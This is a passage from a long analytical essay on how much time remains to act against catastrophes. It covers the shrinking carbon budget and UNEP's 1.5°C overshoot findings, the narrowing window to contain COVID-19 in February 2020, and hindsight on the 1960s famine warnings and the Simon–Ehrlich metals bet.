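At today's emissions, the budget of 130 billion tonnes runs out in three years. That is not the window for action, because nobody can shut down every power station, steelworks and car on one day in 2029. If emissions fell in a straight line, they would have to reach zero in about six years to stay within the budget. The most ambitious path that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) still considers feasible reaches net-zero CO2 around 2050. If emissions fell in a straight line from today's level to zero over 25 years, they would total about 525 billion tonnes, four times the budget.

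By that measure, the window for starting closed in about 2016, the year the Paris Agreement came into force. That is when the remaining budget last stood at 525 billion tonnes, calculated by adding past emissions back to the 2026 estimate. Nobody could have known this then. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that 580 billion tonnes remained from the start of that year, which put the closing date in the spring of 2019.

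This helps answer a common complaint from sceptics that the time left never seems to run out. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) links to its coverage of UNEP's 2016 report, which gave the world only three years to save the 1.5°C target. Ten years later, people again hear that three years are left. The 2016 warning makes sense as the time left to start cutting emissions, and it was about right on the estimates of the day. The three years in the 2026 budget are the time until the budget is used up.

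### Twelve years

The best-known climate deadline, 2030, came from the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C, published in October 2018. The report found that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. In computer scenarios that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, CO2 emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

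The Guardian's headline on the day was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if people didn't address climate change, and later made clear that she hadn't meant it literally. By then people were treating 2030, a milestone on the way to a temperature target, as the date of a disaster, though the IPCC had not predicted any catastrophe for that year.

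The slogan "12 years left" made 2030 sound too alarming, but in a way it also understated the urgency in 2018. People could take it to mean that starting in year ten would be soon enough. In the IPCC's scenarios, emissions had to fall by almost half within those 12 years, so the cuts had to begin almost immediately.

Asayama and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, urged the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly. They feared that if the date passed without visible disaster, some people would decide that scientists had raised a false alarm, and others would give up, believing it was too late. A sense of emergency could also make drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, look acceptable. Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, likewise asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad was going to happen in 2030.

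The case for a date starts from a real constraint, since each year at today's emissions uses up 42 billion tonnes of any carbon budget. A target without a date lets each government leave the cuts to its successors. Dates can also become law. After the 2018 report, the British government asked its climate advisers for a new target, and in June 2019 Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal commitment. An effect on global emissions is harder to find. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, but the slowdown began before the 12-year deadline was publicly known.

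The 2050 date in British law and the 2030 date in the slogan "12 years to limit catastrophe" came from the same scenarios. A government can check in 2050 whether it has reached net zero. But in 2030 the slogan will look false to anyone who took it to predict a disaster by then, even though the world will have missed the milestone behind it by a wide margin. Asayama and colleagues' objection is strongest against dates like the one in the slogan.

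Missed targets also risk causing apathy, whatever the wording. When UNEP announced in September 2026 that warming would exceed the limit, the research group Climate Analytics objected that UNEP had described the problem at length but hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels (*UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'*, 2026).

### Overshoot

UNEP's language about the 1.5°C limit changed within two years. In October 2024 its director, Inger Andersen, warned that the 1.5°C goal "will soon be dead" without immediate action (UN Geneva, *‘Climate crunch time is here,’ new UN report warns*, 2024). A year later UNEP (2025) expected warming to pass 1.5°C within the next decade. According to Eos, the September 2026 report was UNEP's first to call staying below the limit impossible rather than unlikely.

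UNEP's annual *Emissions Gap Report*, which compares countries' plans with what the Paris goals require, followed in October. Its executive summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concludes that overshoot can no longer be kept "limited", defined as passing 1.5°C temporarily by less than 0.1°C. On the lowest path still available, warming has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while countries' new pledges, if all are kept, would cut them by 11–15%.

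For practical purposes, the world can no longer meet the 1.5°C target without overshoot. The remaining carbon budget is only just above zero, and economies can't change fast enough to stay within it. That is a judgement about feasibility, which is less exact than the physics. UNEP bases it on how quickly countries can build wind farms, reactors and carbon storage, taking into account projects already under way. A critic could dispute those limits, but would have to be very optimistic about them to conclude that 25 years of work could be done in six.

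The return to 1.5°C is much less certain than the overshoot. It requires taking roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 out of the air this century and storing it permanently. That is less than eight years of today's emissions, and removing it would lower the temperature by about 0.14°C, at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Argus reports that UNEP doubts even optimistic growth in carbon removal could reverse more than a few tenths of a degree by 2100. Carbon removal is also slow, and some damage during the overshoot, such as the loss of species, would be permanent.

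Every tenth of a degree of warming avoided means less damage, even if the world misses the 1.5°C limit. The limit is not "some magical climate cliff", the climate scientist Andrew Weaver told PBS. According to estimates in Dawn, at least 70% of coral reefs would die at 1.5°C and 99% at 2°C. At least twice as many people would face extreme heat at 2°C as at 1.5°C. Five more years at current emissions add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

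UNEP's figures also make it possible to measure how much less the same effort achieves after a delay, which is rarely possible for other dangers. Cuts of 5.0% a year starting in 2019 would have kept the overshoot below 0.1°C. After six years of delay, the best result is a peak two or three times as far above the limit, and even that requires cuts of 5.7% a year starting in 2025.

### Whether the worst warming has become less likely

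Limiting warming to 1.5°C and extreme warming have both become less likely since 2015. The table shows the warming that assessments projected for this century if governments only continued existing policies, if they kept their Paris Agreement pledges, and if they also met all their net-zero promises.

| Year | Existing policies | Pledges | Pledges and all net-zero promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 4°C | | |
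| 2019 | | 3.2°C | |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 1.9°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 1.9°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

The first figure comes from Dawn and the second from Scoop's *UN emissions report*. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and a summary of it. The pledge figure for 2026 comes from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The other two figures come from Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who worked on the latest report.

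UNEP's projections are levels that warming has about a 66% chance of staying below, so even a projection of 2.8°C leaves a one-in-three chance of more. Lowering the projection reduces the chance of extreme warming proportionally more than the chance of moderate warming. If possible outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6°C, the chance of exceeding 4°C is about a third when the projection is 4°C and around 1% when it is 2.8°C. The real curve probably has a longer upper tail, because feedbacks could turn out stronger than expected, so the true reduction is probably smaller, though still large.

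Some of the fall in projected warming reflects a real reduction in danger, since UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than people predicted ten years ago. If solar panels were always going to become this cheap, the world was not heading for 4°C in 2015, and part of the fall corrects a forecast that was too pessimistic.

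About 0.1°C of the fall in projected warming from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in 2025 came from a change in UNEP's methods, and the other 0.2°C came from policies and new pledges. UNEP added that the coming American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C of the improvement. In 2026 the projection for existing policies didn't change, and the most optimistic case rose by 0.2°C. Rogelj attributes the increase mainly to the United States rolling back its climate policies. NewClimate Institute, which helps run a separate tracker of climate policy, had already found little change in its outlook for four years. Extreme warming is less likely than it seemed in 2015, but most of that improvement happened several years ago.

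UNEP's estimate of the 2035 gap between pledged emissions and a path to 1.5°C shrank in 2026 because UNEP changed the path. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year under the path it used a year earlier, which is no longer achievable. The new path allows higher emissions and a higher peak temperature, which reduces the gap to 16 billion tonnes. Rogelj warned readers not to mistake the smaller gap for progress.

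### Tipping points

Tipping points are the best reason to think that warming has a point of no return. Without them, damage would simply grow in proportion to warming. As an ice sheet melts, for instance, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, and melts faster. Beyond some point, the melting continues even if the climate stops warming.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed the research and gave these estimates:

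| System | Warming at which it tips: best estimate (range) | Time the change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years |

The Atlantic overturning circulation is the system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps north-western Europe mild. Evidence since then points to a worse outlook for coral reefs. Global Tipping Points concluded in 2025 that reefs are already passing their threshold, which it put at a best estimate of 1.2°C of warming.

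The estimated ranges for tipping points are very wide. Today's warming is above the lowest estimate for Greenland and less than half the highest. Even if a threshold is abrupt, planners who do not know where it lies face a risk that rises gradually with warming. If Greenland's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8°C and 3.0°C, each tenth of a degree within that range adds about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Tipping points are therefore a strong reason to avoid every tenth of a degree, but they give no special status to 1.5°C, except that several best estimates lie there.

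A system that takes thousands of years to collapse can sometimes recover from crossing its threshold if the temperature falls again within decades, but reefs don't have that much time. The likelihood of tipping rises with both the height and the length of an overshoot, according to UNEP findings reproduced in *Earth Set to Overshoot Critical Global Warming Threshold, UN Warns* (Consumers' Association of Penang). Möller and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, simulated the two ice sheets, the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation together. They estimate a 45% chance (range 23% to 71%) that at least one of the four will tip by 2300 if the world follows current policies until 2100, even if the temperature later returns to below 1.5°C.

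Some researchers have tried to estimate when the Atlantic circulation might reach a tipping point. A system close to tipping tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) looked for this sign in sea surface temperatures since 1870. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, most likely between 2025 and 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) repeated the calculation with different temperature datasets and different ways of inferring the circulation's strength from them, and got dates ranging from 2050 to 8065. Baker and colleagues (2025) instead used 34 climate models. In all of them, the circulation weakened but did not collapse completely this century, even under extreme warming, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept some of it going.

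The predicted date therefore carries almost no information, though none of this makes a collapse unlikely enough to ignore. If reaching net zero takes 25 years and would prevent the collapse, the window closed in 2025 under the earliest of Ben-Yami and colleagues' dates, but stays open for another six thousand years under the latest.

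## Containing COVID-19 in early 2020

In an epidemic, the time left to act can shrink to weeks or days. On 21 February 2020, when most countries had no confirmed case of COVID-19, a reporter asked Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), whether the outbreak was at a tipping point. Tedros still believed that countries could contain the virus, but said that "the window of opportunity is narrowing" and that they had to act before it closed completely, according to China Daily's *World must act fast to contain coronavirus, says WHO's Tedros* (2020). In a recording from the same briefing, the UN's *WHO / COVID-19 UPDATE* (2020), he complained that governments were not acting or paying quickly enough. Larson's *World has 'window of opportunity' to halt virus spread* (2020) reported that he had already spoken of a "window of opportunity" on 4 February,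 but he didn't describe it as narrowing then.

The warning included a measure (containment) and a harm (wider international spread), but no date. Containment means finding infected people, isolating them and tracing their contacts until no chain of infection is left. Each additional chain makes this harder, so the warning was mainly a claim that the same effort would achieve less later. Ghebreyesus also said that the outbreak "could go in any direction", which would have been true whatever happened next.

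### What the figures showed on 21 February

Ghebreyesus's opening statement, *World Health Organization Press Briefing on COVID-19 Calling for Community Transmission Preparations* (2020), gave that morning's figures as 75,567 cases and 2,239 deaths in China, and 1,152 cases and eight deaths in 26 other countries. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for the same day has a slightly later count of 1,200 cases outside China. The table also includes Larson's figure for 4 February and figures from WHO's reports for 13 and 23 February and Ghebreyesus's *World Health Organization Opening Statement on COVID-19* (2020) from 27 February.

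| Date | Confirmed cases outside China | New in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | 176 | |
| 13 February | 447 | 6 |
| 21 February | 1,200 | 127 |
| 23 February | 1,769 | 367 |
| 27 February | 3,474 | |

More than half of the 1,200 cases were on the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan. Without the ship there were 566, so cases elsewhere had doubled only about every ten days since 4 February. But 114 of the 566 were new that day, a rise of 25%. This is weak evidence of faster growth, because it covers a single day and 100 of the new cases were in South Korea.

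The unexplained cases were stronger evidence. Ghebreyesus was worried about patients who had neither travelled to China nor met a confirmed case. Each of them must have caught the virus from an infected person whom the authorities had missed.

Iran's figures were odder still, with 18 cases and four deaths reported in two days. WHO's report listed 95 deaths among 12,907 cases, or 0.7%, in China outside Hubei, the province where the epidemic began. At that rate, four deaths implied more than 500 cases. Even at Hubei's rate of 3.4%, they implied about 120, and more people would have caught the virus while those four were falling ill and dying. Lebanon had also just found an infected traveller from Iran at its airport, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if only 18 of Iran's more than 80 million people had the virus.

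Less was known about people without symptoms. WHO had recorded 12 of them among 153 cases outside China by 3 February, according to *Novel coronavirus cases outside China reach 153* (2020), and 30 among 1,200 by 21 February. Those shares are a poor guide to how common such infections were, because most countries tested mainly people who were ill. On the Diamond Princess, where Japan tested far more widely, about half of the infected people had no symptoms when tested. So many people could carry the virus without feeling ill, but it was still uncertain how often they passed it on. If they did so often, symptom checks like Lebanon's would miss many of the people spreading it.

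A careful reader could have concluded from that day's figures that the virus was spreading undetected in Iran and probably in other countries, and that stopping it everywhere was already doubtful, but couldn't have told how large the pandemic would be. Countries that the virus had not reached, or had only just reached, still had time to act. Consistent with this, Ghebreyesus asked governments to keep trying to contain the virus while preparing for it to spread in their communities.

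Italy shows how misleading a short list of cases could be. WHO's report listed three cases in Italy, all in people infected in China. The same day, officials in Lombardy announced the first locally infected patients, and less than three weeks later the whole country was in lockdown.

### Why few cases were weak evidence of safety

A confirmed case is a delayed report of an infection, and many infections never lead to one. A rough correction takes both into account:

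infections so far ≈ (confirmed cases / share found) × 2^(delay / doubling time)

In China, the average time from first symptoms to laboratory confirmation fell from 12 days early in the outbreak to three days in early February, according to *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020). Symptoms take about five days to appear, so the total delay from infection to confirmation fell from about 17 days to eight. If infections double every three days and a country finds one in ten, 20 confirmed cases mean about 1,300 infections with an eight-day delay and about 10,000 with a 17-day delay.

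One in ten is a realistic share of infections for tests to have confirmed that spring. *Burden and characteristics of COVID-19 in the United States during 2020* (Pei, Yamana and colleagues, 2021) modelled the American epidemic county by county. SciTechDaily reports its estimate that tests confirmed 11% of infections in March and 25% in December. Another team, working from an unusual surge in flu-like illness, estimated that 8.7 million Americans could have caught the virus between 8 and 28 March (The Scientist's *Study Identifies Abnormal Surge of Flu-like Illnesses in March*). The country recorded fewer than 120,000 new cases in that period, so about one infection in 70 would have been counted. The two estimates are far apart, but both imply that the official count missed most infections.

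Reported cases can also grow faster than infections if countries detect a larger share of them. On 11 March, when WHO (2020) counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, the number outside China had risen 13-fold in two weeks. If infections were doubling every five days, they rose only sevenfold in that time, and the rest of the increase came from countries detecting nearly twice as large a share of them. Case counts alone can't show how much of the rise came from spread and how much from better detection. Counts can also exaggerate a decline. Ghebreyesus warned on 21 February that part of the steep fall in China's new cases came from a change in how China counted them.

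A low count is better evidence of safety if it comes from testing many people chosen at random. If 10,000 random tests all come back negative, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of people are infected. But in a country of 60 million, there could still be up to about 18,000 infections. No country was testing this way in February 2020.

### What a week's delay costs

While an epidemic grows exponentially, a delay of t days multiplies infections by 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time in days. If infections double every three days, a one-week delay multiplies them by 5 and a two-week delay by 25. If they double every six days, a one-week delay multiplies them by 2.2. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, a study of Germany, estimated that early on each infected person infected 0.41 others a day, while 12% of infected people recovered each day. The number of infected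 people was therefore growing by about 29% a day and doubling every 2.4 days, so a five-day delay meant about four times as many infected people.

The window for adding capacity can be very short at such speeds. Suppose a city's health workers can trace the contacts of 200 new infections a day. If the city now has ten a day, doubling every three days, infections will exceed that limit in 13 days. If training more tracers takes ten days, the city has three days to decide. Doubling the number of tracers would delay reaching the limit by only three days, but slowing the epidemic to a doubling time of six days would delay it by 13.

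Fast growth also reduces the value of waiting for better information. The landowner in Arrow and Fisher's example could keep the land, learn its value and then choose. In an epidemic growing this fast, infections increase 25-fold during a two-week study. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* concludes that with growth as fast as early COVID-19 there is "effectively no time to learn about the disease" before deciding, at least until measures are strong enough to suppress transmission. So a government that wants to keep its options open may have to restrict contact first and study the virus afterwards. It can lift a lockdown if the disease turns out to be mild, but it can't give back the lost schooling and income.

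### Simulations of earlier and later action

Lai and colleagues estimated what China would have gained by acting sooner. Their model divided the people of 340 Chinese cities into those who could still catch the virus, those infected but not yet infectious, those who were infectious, and those who had recovered or died. It used smartphone location data to track daily movement within and between cities. They simulated the epidemic with China's measures on their actual dates, then with the same measures on other dates.

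They estimated that mainland China had about 114,000 cases by 29 February and would have had 67 times as many without any measures. The next table compares their results for other starting dates with a much simpler calculation, in which cases double every five days until the measures begin.

| Start of measures | Cases, Lai and colleagues | Cases, simple doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks earlier | 95% fewer | 95% fewer |
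| 2 weeks earlier | 86% fewer | 86% fewer |
| 1 week earlier | 66% fewer | 62% fewer |
| 1 week later | 3 times as many | 2.6 times |
| 2 weeks later | 7 times as many | 7 times |
| 3 weeks later | 18 times as many | 18 times |

The simple calculation almost exactly matches the detailed model's totals, so one can accept them without trusting every detail of the model. The totals depend on how fast the epidemic was growing and on the assumption that the measures would have worked equally well on any date. The detailed model also shows things that the simple calculation can't, for instance that acting three weeks earlier would have cut the number of affected cities from 308 to 61, and that finding and isolating patients early prevented more infections than reducing contact did.

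The percentages also make it hard to see that starting a week later would have added far more cases (about 230,000) than starting a week earlier would have prevented (about 75,000).

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted infections, because they took the virus's properties from patients with symptoms in Wuhan. They also note that their phone data covered few children, that they didn't account for masks or hygiene, and that they couldn't rule out some effect of the weather.

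The Columbia University group behind the American estimate of 11% had also run a simulation of this kind in 2020. They inferred from cases, deaths and travel data how fast the virus was spreading in each of 3,142 counties between 15 March and 3 May. Then they moved the whole sequence of spreading rates forward by one or two weeks. In the first version of the study, from May 2020, this gave the following reductions in deaths by 3 May:

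| | 1 week earlier | 2 weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54% | 89% |
| New York metropolitan area | 86% | 98% |

New York would have gained more from an extra week because the virus was spreading faster there. Johns Hopkins' review of the study, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, objects that the study treats all control measures as one package, which limits its use for policy. The results don't show whether closing schools a week earlier would have done much without the other measures.

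A deeper objection is that both simulations assume what the measures would have achieved. In mid-March many Americans stayed at home because the news frightened them, and the drop in transmission includes the effect of their choices. A government that issued its orders a week earlier couldn't have made people as frightened as they later became. The Columbia group acknowledged that compliance might have been weaker. Some people would also have become cautious without an order, so a further week's delay might have done less harm than the simulations suggest. The results are best read as estimates of the effect of everyone changing their behaviour earlier, which a government can't guarantee.

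### Places that acted early

Comparisons between real places avoid that assumption, but the places also differ in other ways. *Do COVID-19 containment measures work?* summarises research on American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic. Among 17 cities, those that closed schools, churches and theatres early had peak death rates about 50% lower. The effect over the whole epidemic was only moderate, and one of the studies attributes this to cities starting measures too late or lifting them too early.

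Amuedo-Dorantes (2021) found that American counties that adopted measures faster in 2020 had fewer infections. The speed of adoption had no connection with deaths from other causes. If the faster counties had simply been healthier, they should have had fewer of those deaths too.

Other results are weaker. In *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, differences in timing changed the date of the peak by only about a day on average. The effect was much stronger in regions that issued orders late, and the paper suggests there may be a threshold date after which an order does less good. The date of a peak is also a poor measure of success, since a small epidemic and a large one can peak on the same day.

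New Zealand went into lockdown on 25 March 2020 with about 200 cases and no deaths. By the end of the year it had 25 deaths, or about five per million people, while the United States had more than 1,000 per million. China reported 3.2 deaths per million, according to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a review of research from four countries. New Zealand is a remote group of islands that the virus reached late, after its government had seen what happened in Italy, so speed can't explain all of the contrast with the United States. But New Zealand's low death toll does show that its window was still open a month after the WHO warning, while Italy's had probably closed before the warning came.

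### How often pandemics happen

Early action matters more if such pandemics are common. There are enough past epidemics to estimate their frequency without Laplace's rule. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and effective treatments had begun to change how epidemics end. Where they could, they recorded each epidemic's intensity, defined as deaths per year as a share of the world's population.

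They then separated two questions that a simple base rate combines, which are how deadly an epidemic tends to be once it has begun and how many epidemics begin in a year. The pattern of severity seemed to stay the same for centuries. Among severe epidemics, one ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The number of epidemics per year, however, varied widely. Combining the old pattern of severity with the number of epidemics in 2000–2019 gives an estimate for today.

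The first published estimates of pandemic frequency were too high. The team's data page, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), refers to an error in the code, and the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). For a pandemic as intense as the influenza of 1918, Marani and colleagues now give an average interval of 879 years instead of 400, an increase by a factor of about 2.2. The other two corrected figures below are approximations that apply the same factor.

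| Pandemic at least as intense as | Original interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened (2.5 million deaths a year) | 59 years | about 130 years |
| COVID-19 with no control measures (about 20 million a year) | 209 years | about 460 years |
| Influenza of 1918 | 400 years | 879 years |

An event like COVID-19 would then have a probability of about 0.8% a year. The paper's best-known figure, a 38% chance of living through a pandemic similar to COVID-19, is based on the uncontrolled version, a 100-year life and the original interval of 209 years. With the corrected interval, it would be about 20%.

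These figures don't show that the danger has been rising. For an event like 1918, the corrected probability has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89% a year since 1600 and is now at the bottom of that range. Marani and colleagues expect an increase based on other researchers' finding that new diseases emerged more and more often between 1940 and 2000, partly because of environmental change, which can bring people into contact with animals that carry unfamiliar viruses. Each new disease is another chance for a severe epidemic, so if diseases emerged three times as often as now, the chance of an extreme epidemic would roughly triple, to about 2.3% a year for an event like COVID-19.

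The forecast is plausible, but it assumes that new diseases are as likely to become severe as old ones were. Better detection may account for some of the recorded rise in new diseases since 1940. It also helps stop outbreaks early, so new diseases could emerge more often without a matching rise in pandemics. But a base rate from 1600 to 1945 can't include the risk from engineered viruses, because there were none in that period.

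### Reform while people remember

A pandemic also opens a policy window, which lasts while governments remember it well enough to spend money on preventing the next one. Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against, and 11 abstained.

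They had left the hardest question to an annex. Under the agreement, countries are to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly. In return, participating manufacturers are to offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Many poorer countries want binding guarantees, because in 2021 they waited for vaccines while rich countries bought most of the supply. Countries with large drug companies worry that strict conditions would slow down research. The agreement, the main legal response to the pandemic, needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and countries can't ratify it until the annex is finished. Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex, so the agreement was still not in force more than six years after Ghebreyesus's warning.

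Funding has been just as hard to secure. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness required about $10 billion a year in extra international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up that year, raised about $2 billion in its first round. The Assembly that adopted the agreement also approved a WHO budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed, as the United States prepared to leave the organisation. But it also raised member states' compulsory contributions by 20%, so governments had not lost interest altogether.

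None of this lowers the chance that a new virus will emerge. Some of what people learned from COVID-19 did reduce the danger, especially how to develop vaccines faster. China published the virus's genetic sequence on 12 January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public 11 months later. That is still far too slow to contain a virus when cases double every few days. Containment needs laboratories, trained tracers and agreements on sharing samples, which take years to build and must be in place before an outbreak begins. A government that lets them decay shortens its next window for containment, perhaps to nothing, but it probably won't be in office when that matters. If the chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is 0.8% a year, the chance of getting through a five-year term without one is about 96%.

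## Famine and ozone warnings, judged in hindsight

Today's warnings about war, climate and pandemics will take decades to check, but some older warnings can already be judged. In 1967 and 1968, two widely read books predicted that enormous famines were about to begin. In 1974, two chemists warned that the gas in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Neither catastrophe happened, so the outcomes alone can't justify regarding the famine books as false alarms and the ozone warning as a triumph, as most people now do.

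### What the famine books predicted

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. India had just had two bad harvests in a row, and in 1966 the United States sent it about a fifth of the American wheat crop. The Paddocks predicted that from 1975 the United States would no longer have enough to feed the hungry countries. They assumed that Canada, Australia and Argentina would contribute little, according to a *Book Review* from October 1968. So they proposed to sort countries the way army doctors sort the wounded. They thought that Pakistan and Tunisia should get food, that Libya and the Gambia would survive without it, and that India, Egypt and Haiti were hopeless and the United States should abandon them.

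Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford entomologist, published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. Its first sentence, as quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, was "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve to death in the 1970s, and wrote that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". He was claiming, in effect, that the window had already closed. The book's foreword was less certain, and expressed hope that there was still a chance to control population growth in time.

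Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* counts famines that killed at least 100,000 people. The long-run figures below come mainly from Our World in Data (2025):

| Period | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|
| Late 1800s to the 1940s | often more than 10 million a decade |
| 1960s | more than 10 million, mostly in China |
| 1970s | a few million |
| Recent decades | about 1 to 2 million a decade |
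| 2020–2023 | more than 1 million in four years |

The 1970s had terrible famines, including those in Bangladesh in 1974 and in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, but Ehrlich's figure was dozens of times too high. The world death rate also fell, from roughly 12 per 1,000 people a year in 1970 to about 10 in 1980, and it is now below 8. The table leaves out deaths from chronic undernourishment, which kills far more people than famine does. But it already did in 1968, and Ehrlich had predicted an increase.

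The decline in famine deaths may not last. World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* finds that famines killed as many people in the latest five years it covers as from 1990 to 2000. Our World in Data reports that the famine researcher Alex de Waal expects the future of famine to depend largely on war.

### The premise that failed

The prediction rested on simple arithmetic:

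grain per person = (area × yield) / population

The famine warnings were right about population growth. The world added about 750 million people in the 1970s, and its population has risen from 3.1 billion in 1961 to more than 8 billion today. If yields had stayed at their 1961 level, the same fields would now produce over 60% less grain per person than in 1961. But the world's average cereal yield roughly tripled, from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare to more than 4. That is only slightly more than population growth, so the margin was thinner than the outcome suggests.

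Falling birth rates made little difference in the 1970s, though they helped later. Women had about five children on average in the late 1960s and have between two and three today. If population had kept growing at 2.1% a year throughout the 1970s, the world would have had about 100 million more people by 1980, or 2% more, which is far too few to make the difference between plenty and mass starvation.

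Paul Ehrlich and the Paddocks could have noticed the change in yields. The agronomist Norman Borlaug had bred short, sturdy wheat in Mexico that could carry much heavier heads of grain, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. India's wheat harvest in the spring of 1968, when *The Population Bomb* came out, was about a third larger than the previous record. By the end of the 1970s India, which the Paddocks had judged beyond help, was growing roughly enough grain for itself.

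Another, less explicit assumption was that famine comes from too little food per person. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?* attributes part of the decline in famine deaths to rising yields, especially in China and India, which account for well over half of all famine deaths since 1860. But the deadliest famine in history, in China around 1960, resulted from the policies of the Great Leap Forward, when the state took grain from starving villages. A forecast based only on population and harvests would have missed that famine, as well as most recent ones, which have occurred during wars.

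False alarms can cause harm, as the famine warnings did. President Johnson had already held back wheat from India in 1966 to push its government into family planning. If later presidents had followed the Paddocks' advice and cut off all food aid to India, American policy could have caused the deaths that the book treated as unavoidable. In 1976 the Indian government sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure, in a campaign to slow population growth.

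### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought people would always find ways to make resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They imagined buying $200 worth of each. After ten years, Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the basket had risen, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen.

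World population grew by 850 million during the decade, but the metals' average real price fell by 36%, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, as told in HumanProgress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*. (The two figures fit together because American consumer prices rose by almost 60%. A basket that had kept up with inflation would have cost nearly $1,590 in 1990, and 36% of that is about $570.)

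The bet had an agreed measure and a fixed date, which few arguments about catastrophe have. Simon's admirers often treat it as having settled the argument, but metal prices are only remotely connected with famine, and they fluctuate widely. Simon made the bet after the commodity boom of the 1970s and collected as a recession began. Tin was especially cheap because an international scheme to support its price had run out of money in 1985. *Better lucky than good* treats the wager as a short sale, in which Simon in effect sold Ehrlich's metals at 1980 prices and bought them back in 1990, so he would profit from a fall in prices whatever the cause.

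The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski tested the bet with other starting years. According to HumanProgress, which has published a competing analysis, they found that Ehrlich would have won 61% of all ten-year bets from 1900 to 2008, with an average return of 10.5%. Simon would have won again in the 1990s but lost in the 2000s, when China's growth drove up metal prices.

That 61% is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks because the bets overlap. The bet starting in 1950, for example, shares nine of its ten years with the one starting in 1951. The whole record contains only about ten separate decades, and a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time. On this evidence, a ten-year bet on these metals was close to a coin toss for either man.

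Longer periods give a better test. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, moved the start of the bet back to 1900. Simon would have led for the first 99 years, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start. Marketplace (2025) reports a similar finding by Hannah Ritchie of Oxford University, that the five prices have changed little over the past century. The world now uses vastly more of these metals than in 1900, so flat prices are evidence against the view that growth would make them scarce, and they support Simon's general view better than his own bet did.

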